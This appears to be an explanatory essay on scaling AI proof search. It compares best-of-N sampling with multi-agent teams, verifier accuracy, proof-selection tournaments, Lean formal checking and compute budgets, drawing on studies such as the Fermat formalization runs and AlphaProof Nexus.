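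When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore had its own virtual machine.

Anthropic gives no cost for either run. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list price for the model of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the second team's output would have cost about $80,000. The text the agents read would have added to that, possibly by a lot.

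The second team was about nine times faster and had more than ten times as many agents, but it also had a newer model and a considerable head start, so the speedup does not measure the effect of team size. Anthropic gave the team 59 intermediate milestones to prove, the definitions those milestones used, a one-sentence sketch of the route to the theorem and 47 lemmas the first team had already proved. Much of the work of splitting the problem was therefore done before the run began. The run is better evidence that 1,000 agents can share work through ordinary tools without losing track of it.

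Neither team had to discover a proof. The first team followed Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's published exposition of Wiles's argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, called the result extraordinary. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it.

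Working from a known proof suits a large team of agents unusually well. The theorem and the overall approach are already known to be correct, and so are most of the main steps, so nearly every lemma the agents finish brings them closer to the end. A team looking for a new proof can prove hundreds of correct lemmas and then find that the last step of its plan is false. Lean can check that each lemma is correct, but not whether it will be useful. The Navier–Stokes swarm had to search for a new proof in this way, so the Fermat runs are weak evidence of how efficient such a search can be.

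### Managers, shared logs and fixed roles

In one common arrangement, a manager agent keeps the overall plan and gives each helper a clear task, and the helper returns a result. The root agent in OpenAI's Cycle Double Cover run and the lead agent in the second Fermat run were both managers of this kind. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that current agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and response, but do worse as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy.

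The manager can easily become a bottleneck. If the manager of the 1,000-agent team had spent one minute on each helper, a single round of assignments would have taken more than 16 hours, over half of the run. A mistaken plan from the manager can also misdirect the whole team.

A shared log lets agents find work for themselves. Prove2Me is one example, and the second Fermat run used a database as a log alongside a manager. No agent has to read everything, and new agents can join at any time. A log is also useful for small teams. In another Anthropic experiment, agents running on three personal subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. If the log is out of date or hard to search, agents repeat one another's work, as they did in the early Fermat attempts.

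QED instead has a fixed graph of roles. Its designers decided in advance which agent receives which document, so that the verifier does not see the prover's reasoning. A fixed graph is easy to inspect and to restart after a crash. But it can only respond in the ways its designers foresaw, and adding agents does not help unless the graph has work for them.

There is little direct evidence on which structure is best for proofs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested teams on everyday tasks in which each agent represented a different user. A designated leader helped when the agents shared a budget, and some teams stalled as they grew. Agents working on one theorem don't represent users with competing interests, so these results may not apply to proofs.

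### What communication adds and what it costs

Whatever the structure, communication helps most when the work divides into parts. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that teams tend to do well on such tasks. When each step depends on the one before, communication overhead and coordination errors can make a team worse than a single agent. Mathematical proofs can be of either kind. The Fermat proof contains about 29,500 theorems, many of which agents could prove at the same time. In a chain of ten steps where nobody can state the next step before finishing the current one, nine of ten agents would have little to do.

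Communication also spreads errors. Suppose an agent records a lemma that has a 20% chance of being false, and ten agents build on it. All ten then fail together 20% of the time. If the ten agents instead relied on separate, independent lemmas with the same chance of being false, all ten lemmas would be false only about once in ten million times. Samples from one model are less independent than that, but the difference explains why the Fermat agents checked statements before building on them.

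Teams can also fail to use the knowledge of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four language models that mixed stronger and weaker ones. The models answered separately, discussed the question for four rounds and then chose an answer by majority vote. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the teams scored 63%, while their best member alone scored 73.5%.

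Pappu and colleagues also report that, over five benchmarks, teams fell short of the combined coverage of all four models by 6.3% to 41.1%. Combined coverage is a much higher standard than the best single member, and the teams were only half a point to two points behind that member on the four benchmarks that covered general knowledge and science. They also did better than a majority vote without discussion on all five, though by only two points on MATH-500. Discussion therefore seems to have helped the weaker members more than it hurt the stronger ones, but not enough to make the team better than its best model.

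The MATH-500 score rose to 75% when Pappu and colleagues told the teams which member was strongest on each problem, information a real team would not have.

They propose compromise as the explanation. They studied it in exercises where teams rank items by usefulness, such as equipment for surviving on the Moon. When a model with expert knowledge gave its ranking, the others often suggested one halfway between that and their own, even when they knew which model was the expert. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams of eight did worse than teams of two or four. However, compromising also protected teams against a member instructed to sabotage the result.

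Proofs leave less room for this kind of compromise, since a compromise between a correct proof and a wrong one isn't useful. The teams also had no verifier, so a model with the right answer had to persuade the others. In a pipeline with a reliable checker, one correct proof is enough, however many agents disagree with it. Conformity is more dangerous earlier, when the agents are choosing a strategy and the checker has nothing to test yet.

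In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this earlier stage by having groups of agents write more than 10,000 proposals for AI research on 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. The score is 1 if all the proposals are the same and equals the number of proposals if they have nothing in common. Groups whose agents all played junior researchers scored 8.08, while groups whose agents played experts from different fields scored 4.65. However, a model rated the expert groups' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

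Larger groups added little variety. The Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 1.03 per agent in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the group total rose only about 6%, from about 3.1 to 3.3.

The discussion began with more variety when agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, and agents kept criticising one another for longer when they worked in separate subgroups. OpenAI's Cycle Double Cover prompt also kept most agents apart at first. Chen, Tong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to mathematics, where the correct answer limits how varied good ideas can be. Their measure, the Vendi score, also counts a new idea as a gain even if it leads nowhere. For an open problem, variety is useful only if it raises the chance that some agent tries an approach that works, which the score cannot measure.

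## Checking and selecting proofs

A verifier's mistakes have different effects in best-of-N sampling and in a multi-agent pipeline. In best-of-N sampling, the verifier usually checks only finished candidates. Rejecting a correct proof wastes one sample, and another sample may still be correct, but accepting a wrong proof ends the search with a wrong result.

A pipeline also checks lemmas, plans and drafts while the work continues. Suppose a proof rests on 20 lemmas, and each lemma the verifier accepted has an independent 2% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true is 67%. Agents may notice a false lemma when a later step contradicts it, but by then other work may depend on it. Wrong rejections also do more damage than in best-of-N sampling. A verifier that rejects 5% of correct lemmas will reject at least one of 20 correct lemmas 64% of the time, and each wrong rejection can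 make the pipeline rewrite a sound argument or abandon a good plan.

### Selection rules

Majority voting works for numerical answers because software can group equal answers and count them. It does not work for proofs, because two correct proofs of a theorem almost never have the same wording, and every candidate, right or wrong, ends with the same conclusion. Voting on a final number also does not show that the reasoning behind it is sound. Experienced competition mathematicians judged more than 5,000 proofs by language models for *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). When they required a valid proof as well as the right final answer, OpenAI's o3 model scored almost 30% lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8% lower.

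The simplest way to select proofs is to ask a model whether each one is correct and keep any that it accepts. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT‑5's verdict matched the human one 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% rate at which two human judges agreed with each other.

High accuracy on such a test can be misleading. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, scored 65% on the same proofs, better than GPT‑4.1, with a rule that involves no mathematics. The rule marks a proof right if its text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle", and wrong otherwise. It works because the models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used hyphens to separate sections.

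The judge's instructions also make a large difference. Mahdavi and colleagues used a small open model to judge 204 competition proofs. With one prompt, it accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs. Judging each step separately, and rejecting a proof if any step failed, also raised the share but led the model to reject more correct proofs.

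A score can rank proofs that would all pass a yes-or-no check. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and experts scored every proof from 0 to 7. The proofs chosen by yes-or-no verdicts averaged 2.48 points, and those chosen by the team's best scoring system averaged 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62.

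That scoring system used a reference solution and a marking scheme, which don't exist for open problems. In a related test without them, o3 overrated the weakest proofs by 1.7 points on average. Partial credit also makes the result look better than it would for research. Only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof worth at least 6 points, so on the other 15 the selector could only choose among wrong proofs.

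In a tournament, a model compares two proofs at a time. A knockout tournament eliminates the loser of each comparison, while a full tournament compares every pair and picks the proof with the most wins.

| Rule | Model calls for 8 proofs | Model calls for 256 proofs | Can it reject every proof? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One yes-or-no verdict per proof | 8 | 256 | Yes |
| One score per proof | 8 | 256 | Only with a minimum score |
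| Knockout tournament | 7 | 255 | No |
| Tournament of all pairs | 28 | 32,640 | No |

A tournament always produces a winner, even if every proof is wrong, so the winner still needs a separate check.

### The Open Proof Corpus experiment

Dekoninck and colleagues compared four of these rules. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem, then chose among them using a yes-or-no verdict, a score from 0 to 7, a knockout tournament or a Swiss tournament. In the Swiss tournament, o4-mini compared each proof with several others, and a statistical model turned the results into ratings.

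A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Standard selection raised this to 36%, and ranking by tournament raised it to 47%. On the 60 problems for which human judges had graded all eight proofs, the two tournaments did about 10 percentage points better than selection by verdict or score, and the Swiss tournament did 3 points better than the knockout. The tournaments kept improving as proofs were added, but verdicts and scores stopped helping after about five.

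With only 60 problems, a success rate of 47% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and a 3-point difference is about two problems. On a larger set of 134 problems, the Swiss tournament gained 17 points over a single proof. All the rules chose from the same proofs, which removes some of the chance variation from the comparison. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection helped, and fair evidence that tournaments helped more for this model.

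All four rules may have performed worse because o4-mini judged its own proofs. In a separate test, three of four models, including o4-mini, judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs.

Ma and colleagues found the opposite, that their scoring system beat both kinds of tournament. Mahdavi and colleagues then tried both approaches on proofs from the two earlier studies, using two open models and eight random seeds. Neither approach won consistently. Providing a reference solution didn't reliably help either, so the use of reference solutions may not explain why the earlier studies disagreed. With 29 problems, a single problem changes the success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

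The number of model calls may therefore be a better reason to choose one rule over another. Mahdavi and colleagues combined the two: they used a knockout tournament to reduce 256 proofs to 16, then collected 32 verdicts on each of those. That takes about 750 model calls, compared with 8,192 for 32 verdicts on every proof. On one hard Olympiad problem, the combination picked a correct proof half the time.

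### When correct proofs are rare

A verifier that makes few mistakes can still accept mostly wrong proofs. Suppose that 1% of attempts are correct, and that the verifier accepts 95% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 1,000 are correct and the verifier accepts 950 of them. It also accepts 1,980 of the 99,000 wrong ones. Only 950 of the 2,930 accepted proofs, or 32%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of attempts that are correct,

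share of accepted proofs that are correct = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

If p is 0.1%, the share of accepted proofs that are correct falls to 4.5%, and the verifier accepts its first proof after 48 attempts on average. Drawing ten times as many samples produces about ten times as many accepted proofs, but the share that are correct stays the same.

The verifier is still useful as a filter. A mathematician who reads only the proofs it accepts would have to read 22 on average to find a correct one, instead of 1,000 unfiltered attempts.

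A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates and p at 1%, 96% of the proofs that pass both checks are correct. Asking the same model again may help much less. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT‑5 judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard Olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, and GPT‑5 rejected about 85% of them but accepted the other seven. Neither taking a majority vote over five verdicts nor providing a reference solution fixed this, which suggests that GPT‑5 tended to repeat its mistakes.

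Correct candidates can also be scarce in practice. Google DeepMind had a model work through 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct". The QED pipeline has a better record, since experts accepted all 17 proofs that its GPT‑5.5 verifier had passed. But 17 is a small sample, and the true share of wrong proofs among those the verifier passes could still be as high as 16%.

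Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a verifier that accepts some wrong solutions limits accuracy, however many samples are drawn. If 80% of a weak model's accepted solutions are correct, no number of samples will let it match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

They tested this on short programming tasks, using each task's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these wrong programs. Some of these models would not have matched one sample from GPT‑4o even with an unlimited number of samples.

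Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of samples when accepting a wrong program carries a penalty. With a penalty four times as large as the reward for a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. This is because easy tasks get an accepted program within a few samples, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where wrong programs are more common. Likewise, with the verifier in the example above, 98% of accepted proofs are correct on a problem that the model solves in half its attempts, compared with 4.5% on a problem that it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

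The experiments covered only programming, and the best number of samples depends heavily on the penalty. The argument about the limit is more general, but it applies only to verifiers that sometimes accept wrong solutions. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception.

### Best-of-Majority

For problems with a final answer, a scoring model and a vote can compensate for each other's weaknesses. The model's most common answer may be wrong, while a scoring model may give a high score to a rare wrong answer, and more samples bring in more rare answers. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, propose a rule that uses both:

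1. Draw N samples and group equivalent answers.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold.
3. Return the k remaining answers with the highest scores.

In the earlier example, where a model answers 42 in 70% of samples and the correct answer, 105, in 30%, this rule would keep both answers and use the scoring model to choose between them.

Di and colleagues prove an upper limit on the rule's failures. For a problem whose answers are either right or wrong, it has roughly this form, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

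chance of failure ≤ e + ε / √(p × k)

Here p is the probability that one sample gives the correct answer, e is the scoring model's error on that answer, and ε is its typical error over all the answers the language model produces. The theorem also requires somewhat more than 1/p samples. They prove that no rule can do better in the worst case, apart from those omitted factors.

The theorem assumes exactly one best answer. It holds however inaccurate the scoring model is, but the limit is too loose to be useful if ε is large. The theorem sets the threshold at three-quarters of p, which a user working on an unsolved problem doesn't know. If the threshold is too high, the rule discards the correct answer. The guarantee is also weak when correct answers are rare. Suppose the correct answer appears in 1% of samples and the rule returns one answer. With the constant from the proof sketch, ε has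 to be about 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, to bring the second term down to 10%.

The measured gains were modest. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem and one answer returned, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 83.6% accuracy and majority voting gave 86.4%. Best-of-Majority gave between 86% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The rule does not apply directly to written proofs, because nearly every proof appears only once and a theorem can have many correct proofs.

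### What a Lean check settles

When Lean accepts a complete proof, every step follows from the definitions and axioms in the files, barring a flaw in Lean itself. One accepted proof among a million failures is therefore as reliable as one found on the first attempt.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the intended one, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out, and small details can change the statement's meaning. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a conjecture about differences into another claim. In a reply to Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, on a forum for Lean users, Timothy Chow wrote that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a paper.

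Sometimes the original problem is unclear as well, and a proof checker cannot determine which reading was intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem that was stated vaguely on the Erdős website. An AI solution settled one version of it, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that version. After participants in the site's forum agreed on the intended reading, a user asked GPT‑5.2 Pro to extend the argument to it.

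People also have to check the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, but a proof can add others, including the lemma that makes the problem hard. Lean then confirms only that the theorem follows from that lemma. Lean also lets authors mark unfinished parts of a proof with the word "sorry", and a theorem can look proved in the editor while something it depends on is unfinished. A command that lists every axiom behind a theorem reveals both problems.

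The Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter tool, comparator, for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person first writes a file containing the theorem statement. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, including all the definitions it uses, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proof through several independently written checkers. The remaining risks include a mistake in the trusted statement and a bug that affects all the checkers at once.

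A correct proof may not be new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős Problem 397, one of several that AI systems solved around January 2026, had been a question in a 2012 Chinese team selection test. In Google DeepMind's search through 700 Erdős conjectures, human experts counted 13 as resolved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that eight of these already had solutions in the literature and only five seemed new. Finding an earlier solution requires a literature search, and even a careful search can miss an obscure paper.

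A Lean proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it, and for a new theorem, the Lean code may be the only account of why it is true. The proof of Problem 728 first existed only as Lean code, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* later explained it to human readers. Such an explanation was less necessary for the 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because mathematicians already understood the published argument behind it.

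### Checking in Lean during the search and afterwards

If Lean checks a proof only after the search, it can confirm the result but cannot help find it. For example, LeanMarathon, a system that translates written proofs into Lean, formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines, after others had found the proofs with the help of AI. When such a translation fails, the original proof may still be correct but hard to write in Lean.

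During the search, the model receives Lean's error messages as input. These identify the step that failed, so the model can repair it and keep the rest, but they do not show whether the overall approach can work. A lemma the model fails to prove may be false, or it may be true but need a better argument.

*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses of Lean on 14 models. In one test, each model wrote 32 independent proofs of a theorem, and Lean checked them afterwards. In the other, the model wrote one proof, read Lean's error messages and revised it, with at most 32 versions in total. In both tests, the software took only the body of each proof and attached it to the original statement, so a model could not succeed by changing the theorem.

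On 50 competition-style problems, feedback raised the success rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points. On 50 problems that relied on many newly introduced definitions and lemmas, it lowered the rate by an average of 1.4 points. Results on this second set ranged from a gain of 22 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to a loss of 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Five of the 14 models did worse with feedback on the second set, although Klingner and colleagues conclude that it consistently helps across all models. They suspect that some models lose track of earlier errors as messages accumulate. Repeated repairs can also keep a model working on a bad approach that a fresh sample might have avoided.

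A search entirely in Lean also depends on how well the model writes Lean, which was a severe limit in 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a set of university competition problems, while the best specialised Lean model they considered solved less than 19% of the full benchmark. General-purpose models have since become much better at Lean. With feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of Klingner and colleagues' competition-style problems, though the two studies used different problems, so the figures are not directly comparable.

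## Which method gets more from the same budget

### What "the same budget" means

A fair comparison of best-of-N sampling with a multi-agent pipeline gives both methods the same budget, but the outcome can depend on how the budget is measured. Suppose that five copies of a model debate a question for three rounds, reading one another's answers after each round. The debate makes 15 model calls, but it uses more tokens than 15 separate calls would because the later prompts contain the other agents' answers. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) measured such a debate at 19,571 tokens per question, as many as about 22 independent samples. A vote with the same budget would therefore use 5 samples if the tester counts agents, 15 if the tester counts calls, and about 22 if the tester counts tokens.

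The cost of reading grows quickly with the size of the group. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads only the previous round's answers, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of independent samples:

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the fraction of a sample's tokens that are in the answer, with the rest in the question. If r is 0.2, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 23 samples. Twenty agents, also debating for three rounds, make 60 calls but use as many tokens as 212 samples.

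| Unit of budget | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples or model calls | Runs started or requests sent | The length of each one |
| Tokens | Text read and written | Differences in price between models, and between reading and writing |
| Dollars | What the user pays | The computation behind the price |
| Agent-hours | The working time of all agents added together | How much each agent writes in an hour |
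| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | How many machines run at once |

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of organising GPT‑5.5 to prove 398 theorems from recent computer science papers. All four had the same limit on model calls, and tokens were reported separately because some workflows read much more text per call. The best workflow depended on the number of runs. After one run per theorem, a tree search over ways of splitting the theorem had the most accepted proofs. After five runs, a workflow that kept revising its plan was ahead, with at least one accepted proof for 25.4% of the theorems.

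Running attempts in parallel saves time but can waste tokens. *PPDL* (2026) describes an agent for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, with a limit of one million tokens per problem. Parallel attempts explored more possible proofs at each step but reached the limit sooner. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in Lean without running anything in parallel. It took 34 hours to solve problem A5, while AxiomProver, which runs several agents together, took less than nine.

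Dollar comparisons change whenever sellers change their prices. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a list price for GPT‑5.6 Sol of $20 per million output tokens, down from $30 in July. It compares this model with Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, on eight tasks. On a budget equal to the price of five GPT‑5.6 Sol agents, the smaller model did at least as well on four tasks when priced by the rental cost of its processors, and on six when priced by tokens.

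### Ten teams of ten against 100 agents

Wang and colleagues mainly asked how to use a fixed number of agents. For example, 100 agents can each work alone, form one team, or split into smaller teams, such as ten separate teams of ten. They call this last arrangement parallel agent teams. It is best-of-N sampling in which each sample comes from a small team.

They tested these arrangements on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for graphics processors, locating the source of groundwater pollution and completing a proof in Lean. Agents worked for 12 hours on each task except one, which had a limit of six. On most tasks they could submit a solution to an automatic scorer, read the score and try again. Teams also had a shared forum, where agents could post notes on what had worked and what had failed. Teams had no manager or assigned roles. Each agent or team was scored on its best valid submission.

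Wang and colleagues ran about 100 independent agents on each task. From that pool, they estimated the expected best of N by averaging the best score over every group of N runs. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five. This method adapts the pass@k estimate to tasks with graded scores.

The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Averaged over all 12, the teams' advantage grew from 10% with a budget of 10 agents to 27% with 100. Independent agents leveled off earlier. On every task, the best of 50 achieved at least 81% of the gain from the best of 100.

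Wang and colleagues ran teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 on every task, by 8% to 30%, and increasing the team from 64 agents to 100 lowered its score on all four. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. The forum posts suggest that this was partly because agents copied good solutions quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads progress in a small team, but it can leave nearly all the agents in a large team working on the same idea.

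The evidence on large teams is thin, with only one or two runs of 100 agents on each of the four tasks. The largest teams also had a handicap, because the forum's index showed them only unread posts and the newest 100 titles, while smaller teams saw everything. None of the four tasks was mathematical, and even the largest team was a hundredth the size of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm.

Adding a manager made the teams worse. On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned all the work and collected the reports, while the other nine agents could not contact one another. The managed teams scored lower than both the ordinary teams and the independent agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5. The other agents spent time waiting for instructions, and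 every finding had to pass through the manager.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's success with a managed team of 1,000 agents on Fermat's Last Theorem, because those agents could also share results without going through the manager and had a known proof to follow. A manager helps less when nobody knows in advance which experiments will work.

### The mean-and-variance model

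Wang and colleagues explain their results with a short calculation. Let the score of one sample follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score can then be written as μ + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The highest score comes from the highest Z, so

expected best of N samples = μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. All N draws fall below a value z with probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw does. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging z over that density gives

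a_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all z. Computers evaluate it numerically.

| Samples (N) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a_N | 0 | 0.564 | 1.539 | 1.868 | 2.508 | 2.746 |

Going from one sample to ten raises the expected best by 1.5 standard deviations, and going from ten to 100 adds less than one more. For very large N, a_N is close to √(2 ln N), which grows slowly.

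A budget of 100 agents allows 100 samples of one agent, ten samples of a team of ten or one sample of a team of 100. The team of 100 gains nothing from chance variation, because a₁ is zero, so its expected score is its mean. Single agents gain the most from variation but have a low mean. If teams and agents have the same σ, the best of the ten teams has a higher expected score than the best of the 100 single agents when the teams' mean is more than 2.508 − 1.539 = 0.97σ higher. The required lead is 1.30σ with 20 agents and 0.73σ with 1,000. This lead shrinks as the budget grows, so a method that uses more agents per sample can overtake one that uses fewer.

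The only mathematical task of the 12 asked agents to complete a partly written Lean proof, a formalization of Carleson's theorem about Fourier series. Its authors had left gaps marked with "sorry", and the score was the percentage of gaps that an agent filled. A single agent averaged 3.5 with a standard deviation of 4.5. A team of ten averaged 23.2 with a standard deviation of 15.7. The model predicts:

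- for the best of 100 agents, 3.5 + 4.5 × 2.508 = 14.8
- for the best of ten teams, 23.2 + 15.7 × 1.539 = 47.4

The measured values were 19.0 and 54.8. The model underestimated both, probably because the scores were not normally distributed. Scores cannot be negative, but a normal distribution with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5 would put about 22% of agents below zero. The real scores must therefore have been skewed, with a few unusually good runs, which best-of-N sampling picks out.

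| Task | Predicted gain of ten teams over 100 agents | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carleson formalization | +223% | +188% |
| Graph node classification | +13% | +17% |
| Browser exploit | +21% | +17% |
| KDA chunk forward (processor code) | +1% | +40% |
| Kimi-Linear decode (processor code) | −7% | −8% |
| Ad placement | −28% | +1% |

The model predicted which arrangement would win on nine of the 12 tasks, but some of its figures were far off. For ad placement, it predicted that the best of 100 agents would score about 107 on a task with a maximum of 100. Some failed runs had inflated the standard deviation, and the formula predicts a higher best score when the standard deviation is larger, even if low scores caused the spread. For the processor code with a measured gain of 40%, the agents' scores clustered just below a ceiling near 12, but the model assumes a normal distribution,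 which has no ceiling.

The better method on Carleson, the only task about formal proof, also depends on the model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the task with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, independent agents led the teams by about one point at every budget. A team has more room to help when the task is hard for the model than when the model can already make good progress alone.

### When only a complete proof counts

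The Carleson score gave partial credit for incomplete formalizations. None of the runs with the 27-billion-parameter model filled every gap, so they would all have scored zero if only complete proofs counted. A nearly complete proof of an open problem may interest an expert, but it does not settle the problem.

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, give a rule for tasks where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Suppose that one run of a method costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p. A budget of C dollars pays for C/c runs, and they all fail with probability

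(1 − p)^(C/c)

This probability is smallest for the method with the largest −ln(1 − p)/c. If the budget covers many runs, it is best to spend all of it on that method.

If a single agent costs $1 per run and succeeds 5% of the time, ten runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that costs $10 is therefore worth its price only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. On a harder problem, where the agent succeeds once in 1,000 runs, the team needs to succeed about once in 100. When success is rare, a method that costs ten times as much has to be about ten times as likely to succeed. This condition is stricter than the one for graded scores, where a lead of one standard deviation could justify a tenfold cost.

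The rule applies to one problem at a time. Using an average success rate over many problems can lead to choosing the wrong method, for the same reason that it gives the wrong coverage in best-of-N sampling.

Dong and Shigida compared three methods on 216 programming-contest problems, with a limit of $2 or 50 model calls per problem. The first repeatedly asked the model for a fresh solution. The second gave a single agent a terminal in which to write, run and debug code. The third split the budget among three such agents working separately. Repeated fresh attempts solved more problems than either agent method at every level of spending, and also did better per model call. Some of the agents that failed had kept adjusting a wrong approach or fixing unimportant details.

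The contest's judge checked every solution from repeated sampling but apparently only one final solution from each agent run, so repeated sampling may have had more help from the judge. Contest solutions are also short enough for a model to write in one reply, unlike a 20-page research proof.

### Open problems in Lean

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence much closer to research mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus system attempted all 353 problems in a public collection of open Erdős problems written in Lean and solved nine (2.5%). It also proved 44 (8.9%) of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences that a model had translated into Lean, counting only those that a manual review found to be correctly translated and not previously proved.

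They compared four versions of the system:

- The basic version has agents that work separately. Each one edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. When a session ends without a proof, the agent adds a note on what it learned, and its next session starts from there.
- A second version can also send a gap in the proof to AlphaProof, a specialised system for proving statements in Lean, which may return a proof, a disproof or nothing.
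- A third version lets agents share their unfinished proofs through a database. Other models compare these drafts and rank them by how plausible, clear and new they are, and the ranking influences which drafts the agents continue.
- The full version has both AlphaProof and the shared database.

Running several agents of the basic version is best-of-N sampling where each sample is an agent that revises its work. Adding the shared database turns the system into a multi-agent pipeline.

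Tsoukalas and colleagues searched the open problems with the full version, then ran the other versions on the nine Erdős problems it had solved. The basic version also solved all nine. On Problems 125 and 138, the full version was two to five times cheaper than the versions without a shared database, but on the other seven it cost about twice as much for the same success rate. The differences in elapsed time were broadly similar.

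Problem 125 is an example of a task that favoured the larger system. It concerns all sums of two numbers, where the first has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second has only those digits in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, as measured by lower density, and the answer is no. In the example that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof proved three parts of a draft but failed on the main lemma. The agent then split the lemma into smaller ones, which AlphaProof proved. The version with AlphaProof but no database was also more efficient than the basic one on this problem, so the savings may not come mainly from communication.

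The full version had solved all nine problems, so the comparison is biased in its favour, which makes the basic version's success more impressive. The comparison doesn't show which problems only the basic version would have solved, or how many of the 353 it would have solved in total. The full version had just ten attempts at each problem, with ten agents per attempt, which is too few to measure its success rate precisely.

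The reported cost of a few hundred dollars per problem covers only the solved problems. If every one of the 353 problems had cost $300, the search would have cost about $11,800 for each solved problem. The real figure could be higher, because the failed searches ran to the limit of 3,000 sessions.

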